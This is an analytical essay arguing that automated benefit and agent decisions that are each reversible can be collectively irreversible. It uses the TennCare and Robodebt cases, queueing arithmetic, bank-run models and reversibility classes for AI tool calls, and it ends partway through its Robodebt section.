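# Why individually reversible decisions can be collectively irreversible

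## What it means to reverse a decision

Governments and companies use software, and now AI, to decide benefit applications, insurance claims and debt notices. When such a system gets one case wrong, an official can often fix it easily by reopening the file, changing the answer and paying the arrears. But when a single flaw has produced a great many wrong decisions, undoing them all can take longer than the people affected can wait. The decisions may then be irreversible as a whole, even though each one is reversible. Whether they are depends on what counts as reversing a decision, which is less obvious than it seems even in one person's case.

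Carlissa Caudill has stage 4 lung disease and chronic pneumonia. In 2019 she was receiving Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit that brings automatic enrolment in TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid health insurance programme. That year TennCare switched to a new eligibility system called TEDS, which applies written rules and is not AI in the modern sense. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024) that the system made widespread errors in handling people whose eligibility depended on SSI, and that TennCare concluded Caudill belonged to no group it covered. Her coverage ended on September 6, 2019. She reapplied twice, and TennCare refused her both times.

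Reversing the decision took a letter from lawyers, an official who looked up Caudill's SSI payments, a new case and the legal power to backdate. On November 6 TennCare restored her coverage as though it had never lapsed. This corrected her record, but she had already gone two months without treatment that her doctor wanted her to have, because she couldn't pay for it.

DiJuana Davis, another plaintiff, lost more. In the move to TEDS, TennCare merged her family's records with another family's, sent her letters to the wrong address and ended her coverage when she didn't answer them. She was due to have an operation that TennCare had already approved. After about seven weeks TennCare backdated her coverage too, but when she then tried to have the operation, she was pregnant and could not. The court found that the original operation would have spared her the serious complications that followed.

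The difference between correcting a file and restoring a patient matters to anyone planning what AI should be allowed to decide. Proposals for handing over decisions step by step rank them by what is at stake and how easily someone can check and undo the result. Some laws and company policies also rate reversibility. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, preprint, November 2026) ties reversibility directly to permission by letting an AI agent (a program that acts through software tools) make restorable changes on its own, but never irreversible ones. A planner who looks only at Caudill's corrected file will put benefit refusals among the first decisions to hand over, while one who looks at Davis's pregnancy will put them among the last.

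### Reversal, compensation and stopping

Reversing a wrong decision means restoring, as nearly as possible, the state of affairs that would have held without it, rather than the state of affairs on the day before. Without the refusal, Caudill would have had two months of treatment, so reversing it would mean making up for those months in her health as well as in TennCare's database.

Compensation means giving something of value in place of what nobody can restore. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) repeats an example in which a loaf of bread may compensate someone for a lost glass of water but is no substitute for it. Money paid to Davis for her complications would likewise compensate her without reversing them.

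Stopping means preventing new wrong decisions while the past ones stay in force. When engineers find that a new version of a model decides badly and restore the old version, they prevent further bad refusals, but those already issued remain on file and the letters have already gone out. In 2020, TennCare similarly began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person had lost SSI before denying coverage on that basis. The check protects the next person in Caudill's position but does not restore coverage to anyone TennCare had already dropped.

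An agency can easily change a decision for future cases and leave it in place for the people it has already affected. TennCare had sent 5,238 people a letter saying that they could have a hearing only if they thought it had made a factual mistake. It changed the wording after a court hearing in March 2022, but when the court ruled in August 2024, TennCare had still not sent the new version to those people. The plaintiffs did not prove that the old wording was unlawful.

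A similar case in Australia also involved conventional software. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an automated system cancelled the income support of 964 job seekers without anyone considering their circumstances, although a 2022 change in the law required them to be considered. The employment department paused these cancellations on July 4, 2024, but only under one section of the law. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a different section, and the department did not pause those cancellations until late September. More than a year after the first pause, the Ombudsman had still not assessed how well the agencies were correcting the past cancellations, leaving that to a second report.

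*Reversible experiments*, a study of burying nuclear waste, makes the same distinction. It sets two conditions for a reversible technology: people must be able to stop developing and using it, and they must be able to undo its undesirable consequences.

### For whom, by when, at what cost

Caudill could not reverse her own refusal, and neither could the 400 or so people who answer TennCare's phones, since they do not make eligibility decisions. An official with access to the SSI data could. But TennCare has no authority to backdate a benefit that pays Medicare premiums and charges for people on low incomes, so nobody there could have filled a gap in that benefit.

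Pols and Romijn build this dependence into their definition. They propose that a change is irreversible for a particular party if its effects will last at least that party's lifetime, if the party does not have and cannot get the means to undo them, and if they destroy something that the party has reason to think has no substitute. They add a matching clause for changes that create something. Under this definition, a new law can be irreversible for a citizen but reversible for the government that passed it. The focus on a particular party carries over well to automated decisions, but the lifetime requirement does not, because the time available to reverse a decision can be much shorter. Someone with untreated pneumonia has weeks, and Davis's time ran out when she became pregnant.

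An agency's records also limit which decisions it can reverse. The move to TEDS put some people into the wrong household, and TennCare had no way of knowing which people. It relied on them to appeal or apply again, so it could reverse the mistake only for those who came forward.

An older literature on the environment considers the cost of reversal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) suggests in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that reversible and irreversible effects lie on a continuum and that the useful question is what reversal would cost. People can restore a lost forest, though sometimes at a prohibitive price, but they cannot bring back the 200 people a year whom air pollution kills in Sunstein's illustration. Verbruggen's 2013 account, as Pols and Romijn summarise it, covers both cases by requiring that an irreversible change be impossible or extremely costly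 to revoke, as well as long-lasting and without substitute.

When planning how to repair mistakes, it helps to distinguish reversals that are expensive from those that are impossible. More staff, better records or a change in the law can make an expensive reversal feasible, but none of them can undo a death. Most of the problems caused by large numbers of wrong decisions are at first only expensive to reverse, but delay makes some of them irreversible. Davis's operation was ordinary, approved care in August 2019, but a few months later no amount of money could have provided it.

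Sunstein also notes that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs one way. Nothing can undo Caudill's two uninsured months, for example. A usable definition therefore needs the words "as nearly as possible", and somebody has to judge what is near enough. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, accepts this and counts a loss as irreparable even when something can be done about it, if that is not enough. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, systematically reviewed the environmental literature and found that researchers use these words normatively as well as descriptively. Calling a benefit decision "reversible" likewise involves judging how much an applicant can fairly be left to bear.

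Economists use the word in a separate sense, which explains why anyone would start with reversible decisions. They call an investment irreversible when the investor cannot get the money back. If better information is coming, it is worth paying something to keep the choice open until it arrives, and they call that amount the option value. Delegating a reversible decision first preserves such an option, because the people in charge learn how the system behaves while they can still change course. This argument fails if the decision only looked reversible. Sunstein warns that it can also favor acting sooner, because holding back may cause losses that nobody can recover.

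### Rating a single action

Waghmare and Sufi sort the calls that AI agents make to software tools, such as those that edit a file, post a message or change a database, into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify |
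| R2, compensable | A known further step to an acceptable equivalent, at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices: the call disclosed information, destroyed something for good or had another effect beyond recall or compensation | Never act alone |

Exact restoration, the mark of R1, is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Few tools meet these requirements. Of the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, 203 change something, and the registry lists 31 of those as restorable and 115 as irreversible.

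Caudill's refusal meets the first two requirements reasonably well, if TennCare is the one acting. It fails the third, because she learned of the refusal and stayed away from her doctor. On a strict reading, the scheme would also put the refusal letter itself in R4, which includes any intended delivery of content to outsiders. Every benefit decision would then count as irreversible, and the scheme could not rank them by reversibility. It was built for tool calls and would need adapting. Still, the third requirement identifies effects that a corrected file doesn't show.

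An experiment by Waghmare and Sufi shows why "put it back as it was" is a poor definition of reversal. An agent saved a copy of a text file and then edited the original, and in some runs a second writer changed the file afterward. Waghmare and Sufi tried three methods of recovery: restoring the saved copy regardless of later changes, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and merging, which removes the agent's edit and keeps the rest. With no second writer, all three worked on all four test files. When the second writer had changed a different paragraph, restoring the copy erased that person's work every time, the conditional restore made no change, and merging removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, restoring the copy erased the second writer's work, and the other two methods left the file unchanged for a human to resolve.

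The files were small and synthetic, and the edits were made strictly in turn, so the results are weak evidence of how often recovery fails in practice. But they show that a file can match its original state exactly even though someone's legitimate work has been lost. The same problem arises on a larger scale when later decisions are based on a wrong one.

The ratings are less reliable than the experiment. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, and 75 of those ratings matched the registry. This 51% match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because the registry is a draft made with AI assistance and the review contains known mistakes. It also doesn't measure agreement between independent judges, because Sufi is a co-author who approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools, and there was no second reviewer.

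The mismatch does show how much the ratings depend on assumptions. The sample included all 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, but the review gave that rating to only two tools in total. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have observed the change and who would carry out the recovery, which are also the differences between Caudill's file and Caudill.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, published in April, offer a tidier definition. They sort an agent's actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. An action $a$ is reversible if there is an inverse action $a^{-1}$ such that doing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ amounts to doing nothing:

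$$a^{-1} \circ a = \mathrm{id}$$

Compensable actions cannot be undone but can be acceptably repaired, as when someone corrects a mistaken email with a follow-up or cancels a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as a settled payment, can be neither undone nor acceptably repaired, except at a prohibitive cost.

The definition asks only whether an inverse exists. It leaves open who may perform it, how soon, and whether anyone kept the necessary records. The equation also assumes that nothing happens in between. Suppose a colleague does $b$ after the agent has done $a$. Reversal, in the sense of reaching the state that would have held without $a$, now requires

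$$a^{-1} \circ b \circ a = b$$

and this holds if $a$ and $b$ give the same result in either order. Edits to separate paragraphs do, and edits to the same line generally don't. Restoring a saved copy is not really an inverse at all, since it turns every later state into the saved one, whatever $b$ was. Zhai and colleagues list creating a file and deleting it as a reversible pair. That is right until a colleague has written something in the file.

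One measure, the reversibility ratio, is the share of a task's available tools whose actions are idempotent or reversible. It counts each tool once, however often the agent uses it, so the score is the same whether the agent makes one reversible decision or a million.

### From one decision to a class

Decisions belong to the same class, and can be counted together, when the same model or rule makes them for the same purpose. One flaw can therefore affect them all. Eligibility checks in TEDS form a large class. Before the pandemic, TennCare handled roughly 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 other rechecks every month.

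A common flaw is a single defect that makes many decisions in a class wrong for the same reason. The Turners, a Tennessee family, were affected by both a common flaw and an isolated error. A worker's error caused the problem with their newborn son's coverage. His two older siblings were left out because of a defect in TEDS, which failed to give children a transitional form of coverage automatically when it had authorised that coverage for their parents. Fixing the worker's error meant correcting one file. The defect could affect any child in the same position, and correcting the two siblings' files did not help the others.

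A common flaw need not make every decision wrong. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee accepted that TEDS works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people. But in August 2024, five years after Caudill got her coverage back, it also found that class members who had lacked the plaintiffs' luck, persistence or lawyers "have not yet had their coverage reinstated and backdated". The court then ordered the two sides into mediation, with a hearing on remedies to follow if they could not agree, according to the Tennessee Justice Center, which helped bring the case. Backdated coverage may still pay an old medical bill, but it comes too late for an appointment that someone skipped in 2019.

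Each of those people might have been helped in time, as Caudill partly was, if theirs had been the only case. A class of decisions is collectively irreversible when someone could reverse any one of its wrong decisions alone, but nobody can reverse them all with the means available before the delay defeats the purpose.

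## Why reversing each decision does not mean reversing them all

The argument that a class of decisions can be collectively irreversible has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone can reverse any one wrong decision in the class, provided that it is the only one waiting.
2. A common flaw makes many decisions in the class wrong.
3. The same staff, records and legal powers have to serve everyone affected, and they can handle only so many cases a day.
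4. A reversal that comes too late no longer restores what the person would have had.
5. Therefore, if the flaw makes more decisions wrong than the staff can correct in time, nobody can reverse them all, although someone could have reversed any one of them.

The conclusion follows, but it is conditional. Whether it applies to a real class of decisions depends on how many people the flaw affects and how quickly the office can review their cases. A flaw that affects 50 people does no such damage in an office that can review 1,000 cases a day.

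Schemes that rate single actions address only the first premise. Zhai and colleagues exclude the time an agent has already spent from the decision to roll an action back. Waghmare and Sufi allow a tool's record to include an undo window, but the rating still describes a single call, and neither scheme covers a queue.

### From "each" to "all"

It is easy to slip from "we can reverse each of these refusals" to "we can reverse all of these refusals". Write $R_i$ for "someone reverses decision $i$ in time" and $\Diamond$ for "it is possible that". Then

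$$\forall i\;\Diamond R_i \quad\text{does not imply}\quad \Diamond\;\forall i\;R_i$$

Decisions are individually reversible if, for each one, there is a possible course of events in which somebody reverses it. They are collectively reversible only if a single possible course of events contains all the reversals. Individual reversibility guarantees collective reversibility if reversing one decision uses up nothing that the others need, but not if the reversals all draw on something limited.

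Banks are the classic example. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains that they let depositors withdraw at any time but make loans that nobody can sell quickly at a high price. The explanation uses a model from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983), in which each depositor puts one unit into a bank, which invests it for two periods. If the bank ends the investment after one period, it gets back only what it put in. Some depositors find that they need their money early, while the rest can wait. The bank promises early withdrawers a little more than they deposited, which insures depositors against the risk of needing their money early.

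Any one depositor may be able to withdraw money from a bank early even when all of them together cannot. Suppose 100 depositors each put in 1 unit, the bank's investments double if left alone, and anyone who withdraws early gets 1.25 units. If 25 people withdraw early, the bank cashes in 31.25 units to pay them. The other 68.75 grow to 137.5, so each of the remaining 75 depositors gets about 1.83. If all 100 ask for their money early, the bank can raise only 100 units. It pays people in the order they line up, so the first 80 get 1.25 each and the last 20 get nothing.

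The comparison with wrong decisions is imperfect, because depositors run partly because they expect others to. In the example, a patient depositor does better by waiting if fewer than 60 people withdraw, and by joining the line if more than 60 do. A rumor can therefore ruin a healthy bank, and a believable government guarantee can save it. In the simplest version of the model, the guarantee costs nothing because people who trust it have no reason to run. But someone who lost benefits because of a faulty rule has a real claim, whatever other people do. Promising to review every case won't shorten the wait unless someone also provides the reviewers.

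A bank can also run out of money before it reaches the last depositor in line, whereas a reviewing office can work through more of its queue each day and eventually reverse the last claimant's decision. The argument therefore needs the premise that a reversal can come too late to serve its purpose. Without that premise, a long queue would be a nuisance, but every decision in it would still be reversible.

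Banks have sometimes stopped runs by suspending withdrawals. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, this works perfectly if the bank knows how many depositors need their money early. If it doesn't know, it may suspend too soon and leave some of those people without money when they need it. An agency that asks everyone to wait their turn has a similar problem, because it may not be able to tell from its files how long each person can wait. Deposit insurance works better in the model. The government pays for it with a tax that it can collect even from people who have already withdrawn, whereas a bank cannot take back what it has paid out. The amount of assets the bank sells then no longer depends strictly on how many people want to withdraw. A government could similarly help with a queue of wrong decisions by moving reviewers over from other agencies, if they had the skills and the legal authority.

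### How the waiting adds up

A small model gives the size of the problem. Suppose a system makes $r$ decisions a day and a common flaw makes a share $p$ of them wrong. The agency takes $D$ days to recognise the flaw and stop the decisions, so $D$ is the detection delay. By then the number of wrong decisions is

$$N = rpD$$

If the reversal capacity is $m$ cases a day, clearing them takes $N/m$ days.

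Count one person waiting for one day as a case-day. On the day of the stop, $N$ people are waiting, and $t$ days later $N - mt$ of them still are. Adding up the whole wait after the stop gives

$$\int_0^{N/m} (N - mt)\,dt = \frac{N^2}{2m}$$

On a graph, this is the area of a triangle $N$ high and $N/m$ long. Equivalently, $N$ people wait an average of $N/(2m)$ days each.

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day, about ten times the rate at which TennCare handled renewals and other rechecks before the pandemic. Suppose also that 2% of the decisions are wrong, that nobody recognises the flaw for 180 days, and that the office can review 1,000 cases a day. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real agency. By the time the office stops the system, it has made 360,000 wrong decisions. Clearing them takes 360 days and adds up to 64.8 million case-days of waiting. The people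 affected had already waited 90 days on average before the stop, which adds another 32.4 million.

Each day that the flaw goes unnoticed adds 2,000 wrong decisions, which take two days to reverse. If the agency takes 360 days to notice the flaw instead of 180, the number of wrong decisions doubles, but the total waiting after the stop quadruples to 259.2 million case-days, because twice as many people wait twice as long on average. Doubling the decision rate or the share of errors has the same effect, while doubling the reversal capacity only halves the waiting.

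All this assumes the office knows which decisions are wrong. TennCare did not know which people its new system had put into the wrong household. If the records don't show which decisions are wrong, the office in the example has to review all 18 million decisions from the 180 days. At 1,000 a day, that takes 18,000 days, or about 49 years. Reviewers would check 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, and the average person with a wrong decision would wait more than 24 years. If a database search could narrow the 18 million decisions to one million without missing any wrong ones, the review would take less than three years.

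In this model, waiting makes a wrong decision irreversible only if there is a deadline for reversing it. Suppose a reversal works only within 60 days of the wrong decision and that, as in the easier case, the office has a list of the 360,000 wrong decisions. On the day of the stop, 240,000 of them are already more than 60 days old, so late detection alone has put them beyond reversal. The other 120,000 are still in time, but the office can review only 60,000 cases in the next 60 days. Whatever order it reviews them in, at least 60,000 more people will miss the deadline for lack of staff.

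The order in which the office handles cases still matters. If it starts with the oldest, which may seem fairest, it helps nobody in time, because it spends the first 240 days on cases that were too old from the start, and by then the rest are too old as well. If it starts with the newest, it reaches 40,000 people before their deadlines. To reach 60,000, it would have to skip the cases that have already expired and work on those about to expire.

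The model assumes that all reviews take the same amount of time, that reviewers make no mistakes and have no other work, and that the agency can find everyone it has wronged. Most of these assumptions make the wait look shorter than it would be, but the model also assumes a fixed capacity, which can make the wait look longer.

### Do the costs grow faster than the errors?

People sometimes defend the argument by saying that the total cost of many errors is not simply the sum of their individual costs. Whether that is right depends on which cost they mean and how the agency makes its repairs.

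In some cases the cost per error does rise with the number of errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) presents an economic model of farms that take advice from machine-learning systems. When many farms use the same system, its errors can make them all apply too much fertilizer at once, or all too little, and the model includes a cost that grows with the square of the total imbalance. If one farm overshoots by one unit, the cost is 1. If 100 farms each overshoot by one unit, the total is 100 units and the cost is 10,000, or 100 per farm. If each farm's one-unit error were independent and equally likely to go either way, most of the errors would cancel, and the expected cost would be 100, or 1 per farm.

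The squared cost is an assumption of that model, which was calibrated with data from Moroccan cereal farming, and this cost measures harm rather than repair. But the cost of repair could follow the same pattern. If an agency needs the same few specialists for every case, it may have to pay more for each extra hour of their time, and repair it could afford for 1,000 people may be unaffordable for 360,000. This supports the conclusion that a class of decisions can be irreversible as a whole.

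This can happen even if the price of a review doesn't rise. In the waiting-time model, every review takes the same amount of labor, so reversing 720,000 decisions takes twice the labor of reversing 360,000. But the total time people wait quadruples, entirely because the agency's capacity is fixed. The claim that costs do not add up is therefore true here of the waiting, which makes reversals late, but not of the labor.

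The conclusion fails if the work per case falls steeply as the number of cases rises. If one database command can recompute every wrong decision, writing and testing it takes about as much work for 360,000 people as for 360, and nobody has to wait behind anyone else. Such a remedy is more likely when the decisions share a flaw, because unrelated mistakes would each need a separate explanation. This objection, the most serious one to the argument, challenges the premise that the reversals compete for capacity. It succeeds wherever a single remedy can restore what people lost as well as correct their records.

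An agency may also be able to add reviewers. If its capacity grows in proportion to the number of errors, so that $m = kN$, then clearing takes $1/k$ days however large $N$ is. The total wait becomes

$$\frac{N^2}{2kN} = \frac{N}{2k}$$

and the quadratic term is gone. Twice as many errors now mean twice as much waiting, and each person waits no longer than before. Hiring in practice would probably fall somewhere between this and a fixed staff. The table compares them, with a middle case in which the office starts at 1,000 reviews a day and new recruits add ten more each day.

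| Reversal capacity | 360,000 errors | 720,000 errors | Growth in total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1,000 a day | 360 days, 64.8 million case-days | 720 days, 259.2 million case-days | 4 times |
| Starts at 1,000 and rises by 10 every day | 186 days, 39 million case-days | 292 days, 126 million case-days | 3.2 times |
| Grows in proportion to the errors | 360 days, 64.8 million case-days | 360 days, 129.6 million case-days | 2 times |

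Even if the agency recruits reviewers steadily, waiting time grows faster than the number of errors. To eliminate this effect, the agency needs the extra reviewers from the start, in proportion to the number of errors.

### Why a common flaw arrives as one lump

An organisation that makes millions of decisions will get some wrong even if no flaw connects them, but it can usually plan for these errors. Suppose a system makes 360,000 independent errors over ten years, or about 100 a day. The daily number will typically vary by about 10 either way, so an office that can review 130 cases a day as complaints come in will seldom fall far behind.

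Now suppose the same 360,000 errors come from one flaw that runs for 180 days before anyone discovers it. The ten-year average is the same, but an office that can review 130 cases a day needs more than seven and a half years to clear the backlog. To clear it in one year, the office would need to review nearly 1,000 cases a day, and most of that capacity would be idle for the rest of the decade. Few managers would pay for that capacity based on the average error rate.

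Independent errors are easy to plan for because they average out. If $n$ decision-makers each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$, then the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\sigma^2$$

As the number of decision-makers $n$ grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, while the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies AI agents trading in simulated financial markets, likewise predicts that the correlated part of the risk will persist as the number of agents grows. Its experiments found agents failing together, but did not test the effect of adding more agents.

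Correlation also makes a second opinion less useful. If two models each get 2% of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same case only 0.04% of the time. If they share all their errors, that rises to 2%, and asking the second model adds nothing. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore proposes judging a set of models by how likely they are to fail together, as well as by their individual error rates. Likewise, an appeal that goes back to the same model with the same information will probably get the same wrong answer, so it adds work but no reversal capacity.

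Agencies could share the cost of a reserve of reviewers, as banks share an insurance fund, but this would be affordable only if flaws in their AI models came to light at different times. If many agencies used the same model, one flaw could send all of them to the reserve in the same month. Using different models may not be enough to prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the right answers, and that the problem was worse among larger models and among models from the same company. In the study of simulated markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker ones from the same company, which suggests that a shared company matters less. Both results are some reason to expect more capable models to share more of their errors.

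*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that worries about everyone using one algorithm are overdone. It is mainly about hiring. If 90 firms have one job each and there are 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. That reasoning does not carry over to benefits, where the number of places isn't fixed and everyone who meets the conditions should be accepted. If a rule wrongly refuses 7,200 people in a month, nobody else receives benefits in their place.

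Another of their points does apply here. A fault may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm produces all the outcomes than when many algorithms interact. If so, a shared system could shorten the detection delay, and halving that delay would cut the waiting after the stop to a quarter. A shared flaw might then do less harm than the same number of scattered mistakes that nobody traces, but everyone it had already affected would still need a reversal.

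### Related ideas in economics

Economists have described several other ways in which small decisions add up to a result that is hard to change. In 1966 the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn called one of them the "tyranny of small decisions", in an article quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). The railway to Ithaca, New York, ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable, so travelers went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line lost money and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of people who had wanted it to be there when they needed it. They had chosen how to make each journey but had never had the chance to vote on closing the line.

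Kahn's travelers and the railway each decided sensibly by their own standards. Asking each traveler whether they wanted to keep the railway might have saved it, but nobody did. When decisions share a flaw, by contrast, each one is mistaken, and would be even if it were the only one. The right answer for wrongly refused claimants is already known, or soon will be, but they lack someone to carry it out in time.

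Lock-in is another neighbor of the argument. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. The more people drive on one side, the safer it is to join them, so a small early lead can settle the matter for good. In his formal model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Each earlier user of a technology adds a fixed amount $s$ to what it is worth to a newcomer. Someone who would otherwise prefer B by an amount $d$ will choose A once

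$$n_A - n_B > \frac{d}{s}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier users. If $d$ is 10 and $s$ is 1, a lead of 11 users is enough. After that everyone chooses A, including people who would have been better off if B had gained the early lead. Both this paper and the published version of the theory, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, conclude that standard policy measures, such as taxes and subsidies, may not be enough to shift the result.

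Drivers locked into one side of the road have nearly the opposite problem from claimants in a queue of wrong refusals. One driver who changes sides alone will cause an accident, but if everyone changes at once, they can all drive safely on the other side. One refused claimant can get a reversal quickly if no one else is asking, but when everyone asks at once, most have to wait, and coordination alone does not add reviewers. The two problems can occur together when later decisions build on a wrong one and make it harder to change.

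Option value, the economists' reason for starting with reversible decisions, is closer still. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty can reduce the net benefits of an activity that damages the environment. A simple example, not theirs, explains why. Suppose that developing a valley is worth 10. Preserving it will turn out to be worth 20 with a probability of 40%, and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 8. Anyone who has to choose now should develop. But someone who can wait until the value of the valley is known will preserve it if it is worth 20 and develop it if it isn't, which gives an expected value of

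$$0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 10 = 14$$

It is therefore worth paying up to 4 to wait. If people could restore the valley at no cost, they would gain nothing by waiting, because they could develop it at once and change their minds later.

Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. According to Rauchs and Willinger's *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), the result is that a rational person who expects to know more before choosing again will take a less irreversible position today. Their experimental subjects largely behaved that way. The result holds for all-or-nothing choices but not always for choices of degree, such as how many decisions to hand over. Delay also gains nothing if it cannot reduce ignorance, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out. For example, keeping a system on trial for a year is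 of little use if nobody checks its decisions.

Decision-makers can use option value to decide how to act on irreversibility once someone has recognised it. A planner who applies it to benefit refusals one at a time will find each easy to reverse and conclude that waiting is worth nothing, even for a million refusals. This repeats the mistake of assuming that all the decisions can be reversed because each one can. If the planner treats all the refusals as a single choice, waiting can be worth a great deal, depending largely on how many decisions the system would make before anyone learned that it was flawed.

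## How many decisions are made before a flaw is found

A flawed system keeps making wrong decisions until somebody stops it, so the number of wrong decisions depends on the detection delay, the $D$ in $N = rpD$. The delay starts with the first wrong decision. Later, someone affected complains, and later still somebody realises that many complaints share a cause. The organisation then has to admit that it is at fault and, finally, stop the system. Different people usually take these steps, and a claimant who complains or a lawyer who works out the cause cannot stop the system themselves.

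Australia's Robodebt scheme went through all these stages between 2015 and 2019. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), established much of who knew what and when, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview. The scheme applied a simple rule using conventional software, not modern AI.

### How Robodebt lasted more than four years

Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits service Centrelink, used the scheme to recover money from people it suspected of not declaring all their earnings. By law, a person's benefit depended on their actual earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Unless the person supplied better figures, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights and charged them for any benefit they would not have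 been due at that income.

Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. She truthfully declares no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 and to owe much of her benefit back.

Before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but its officers investigated only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and they could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find the evidence, sometimes from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. After the full online launch in September 2016, the department sent about 20,000 notices a week, as many as it had once handled in a year, according to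 the Australian Senate.

Some officials knew of the problem before the scheme began. According to the lawyers' magazine LSJ, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received advice in November 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to the cabinet in March did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

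After small pilots, the Department of Human Services began raising debts in bulk in July 2015, with staff doing by hand what software would later do. By December 2016, journalists were reporting on many people with demonstrably wrong debts. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, explained the common flaw in a letter to the minister, saying that averaging was producing inaccurate results.

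Stopping the scheme took almost three more years. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, but continued averaging afterward. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported that the system's rules accurately captured the legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. In June 2017, according to a Victoria Legal Aid timeline, a Senate committee recommended that the government put the scheme on hold. In August 2018 a law firm sent the government draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the government neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

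Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and the following month government lawyers advised that averaging her income could not establish that she owed anything. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. It also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. On November 19, 2019, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

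Parliament of Australia's *Centrelink's compliance program* gives the department's own figures for the number of reviews it completed each financial year and the share that ended in a debt. SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected* reports that the department raised more than 133,000 debts in the second half of 2016. These figures allow a rough count of the debts at each stage.

| Date | What happened | Debts raised by then |
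|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Officials receive advice that averaging conflicts with the law | None |
| July 2015 | The department starts raising debts in bulk | A small number, from pilots |
| December 2016 | The Council of Social Service tells the minister about the flaw | About 233,000 |
| June 2017 | A Senate committee recommends putting the scheme on hold | About 259,000 |
| August 2018 | Outside lawyers draft advice against averaging | More than 424,000 |
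| September to November 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises against averaging and the minister stops it | More than 687,000 |

These totals include debts that the department calculated from payslips or bank statements. Manthorpe (2021), then Ombudsman, reports in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* that 525,648 debts, about 70% of the total, relied at least partly on averaging. The government later agreed to refund or cancel them. Some of the people charged may have owed something, but averaging could not show how much.

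About two-thirds of the debts were raised after December 2016, a period that covered about two-thirds of the scheme's duration. The department raised roughly 13,000 debts a month up to the end of 2016 and 22,000 a month in the year to June 2019, so a month's delay late in the scheme affected more people than a month's delay near the start. The Canberra Times' *More than 500m raised as robodebt ramped up* reports about 193,000 notices in the nine months to March 2019, 18.5% more than the debts raised in the whole previous financial year. The draft legal advice had arrived early in those nine months.

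### Why each case looked like an ordinary mistake

Someone who receives a debt notice has only one case to go on. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) quotes the Ombudsman's 2017 findings that the Robodebt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, and that many people who complained had not realised the department would average their income. Some had gone online and confirmed their total earnings for the year, because the total was right. Nobody had warned them that the software would then spread it over fortnights when they had not worked.

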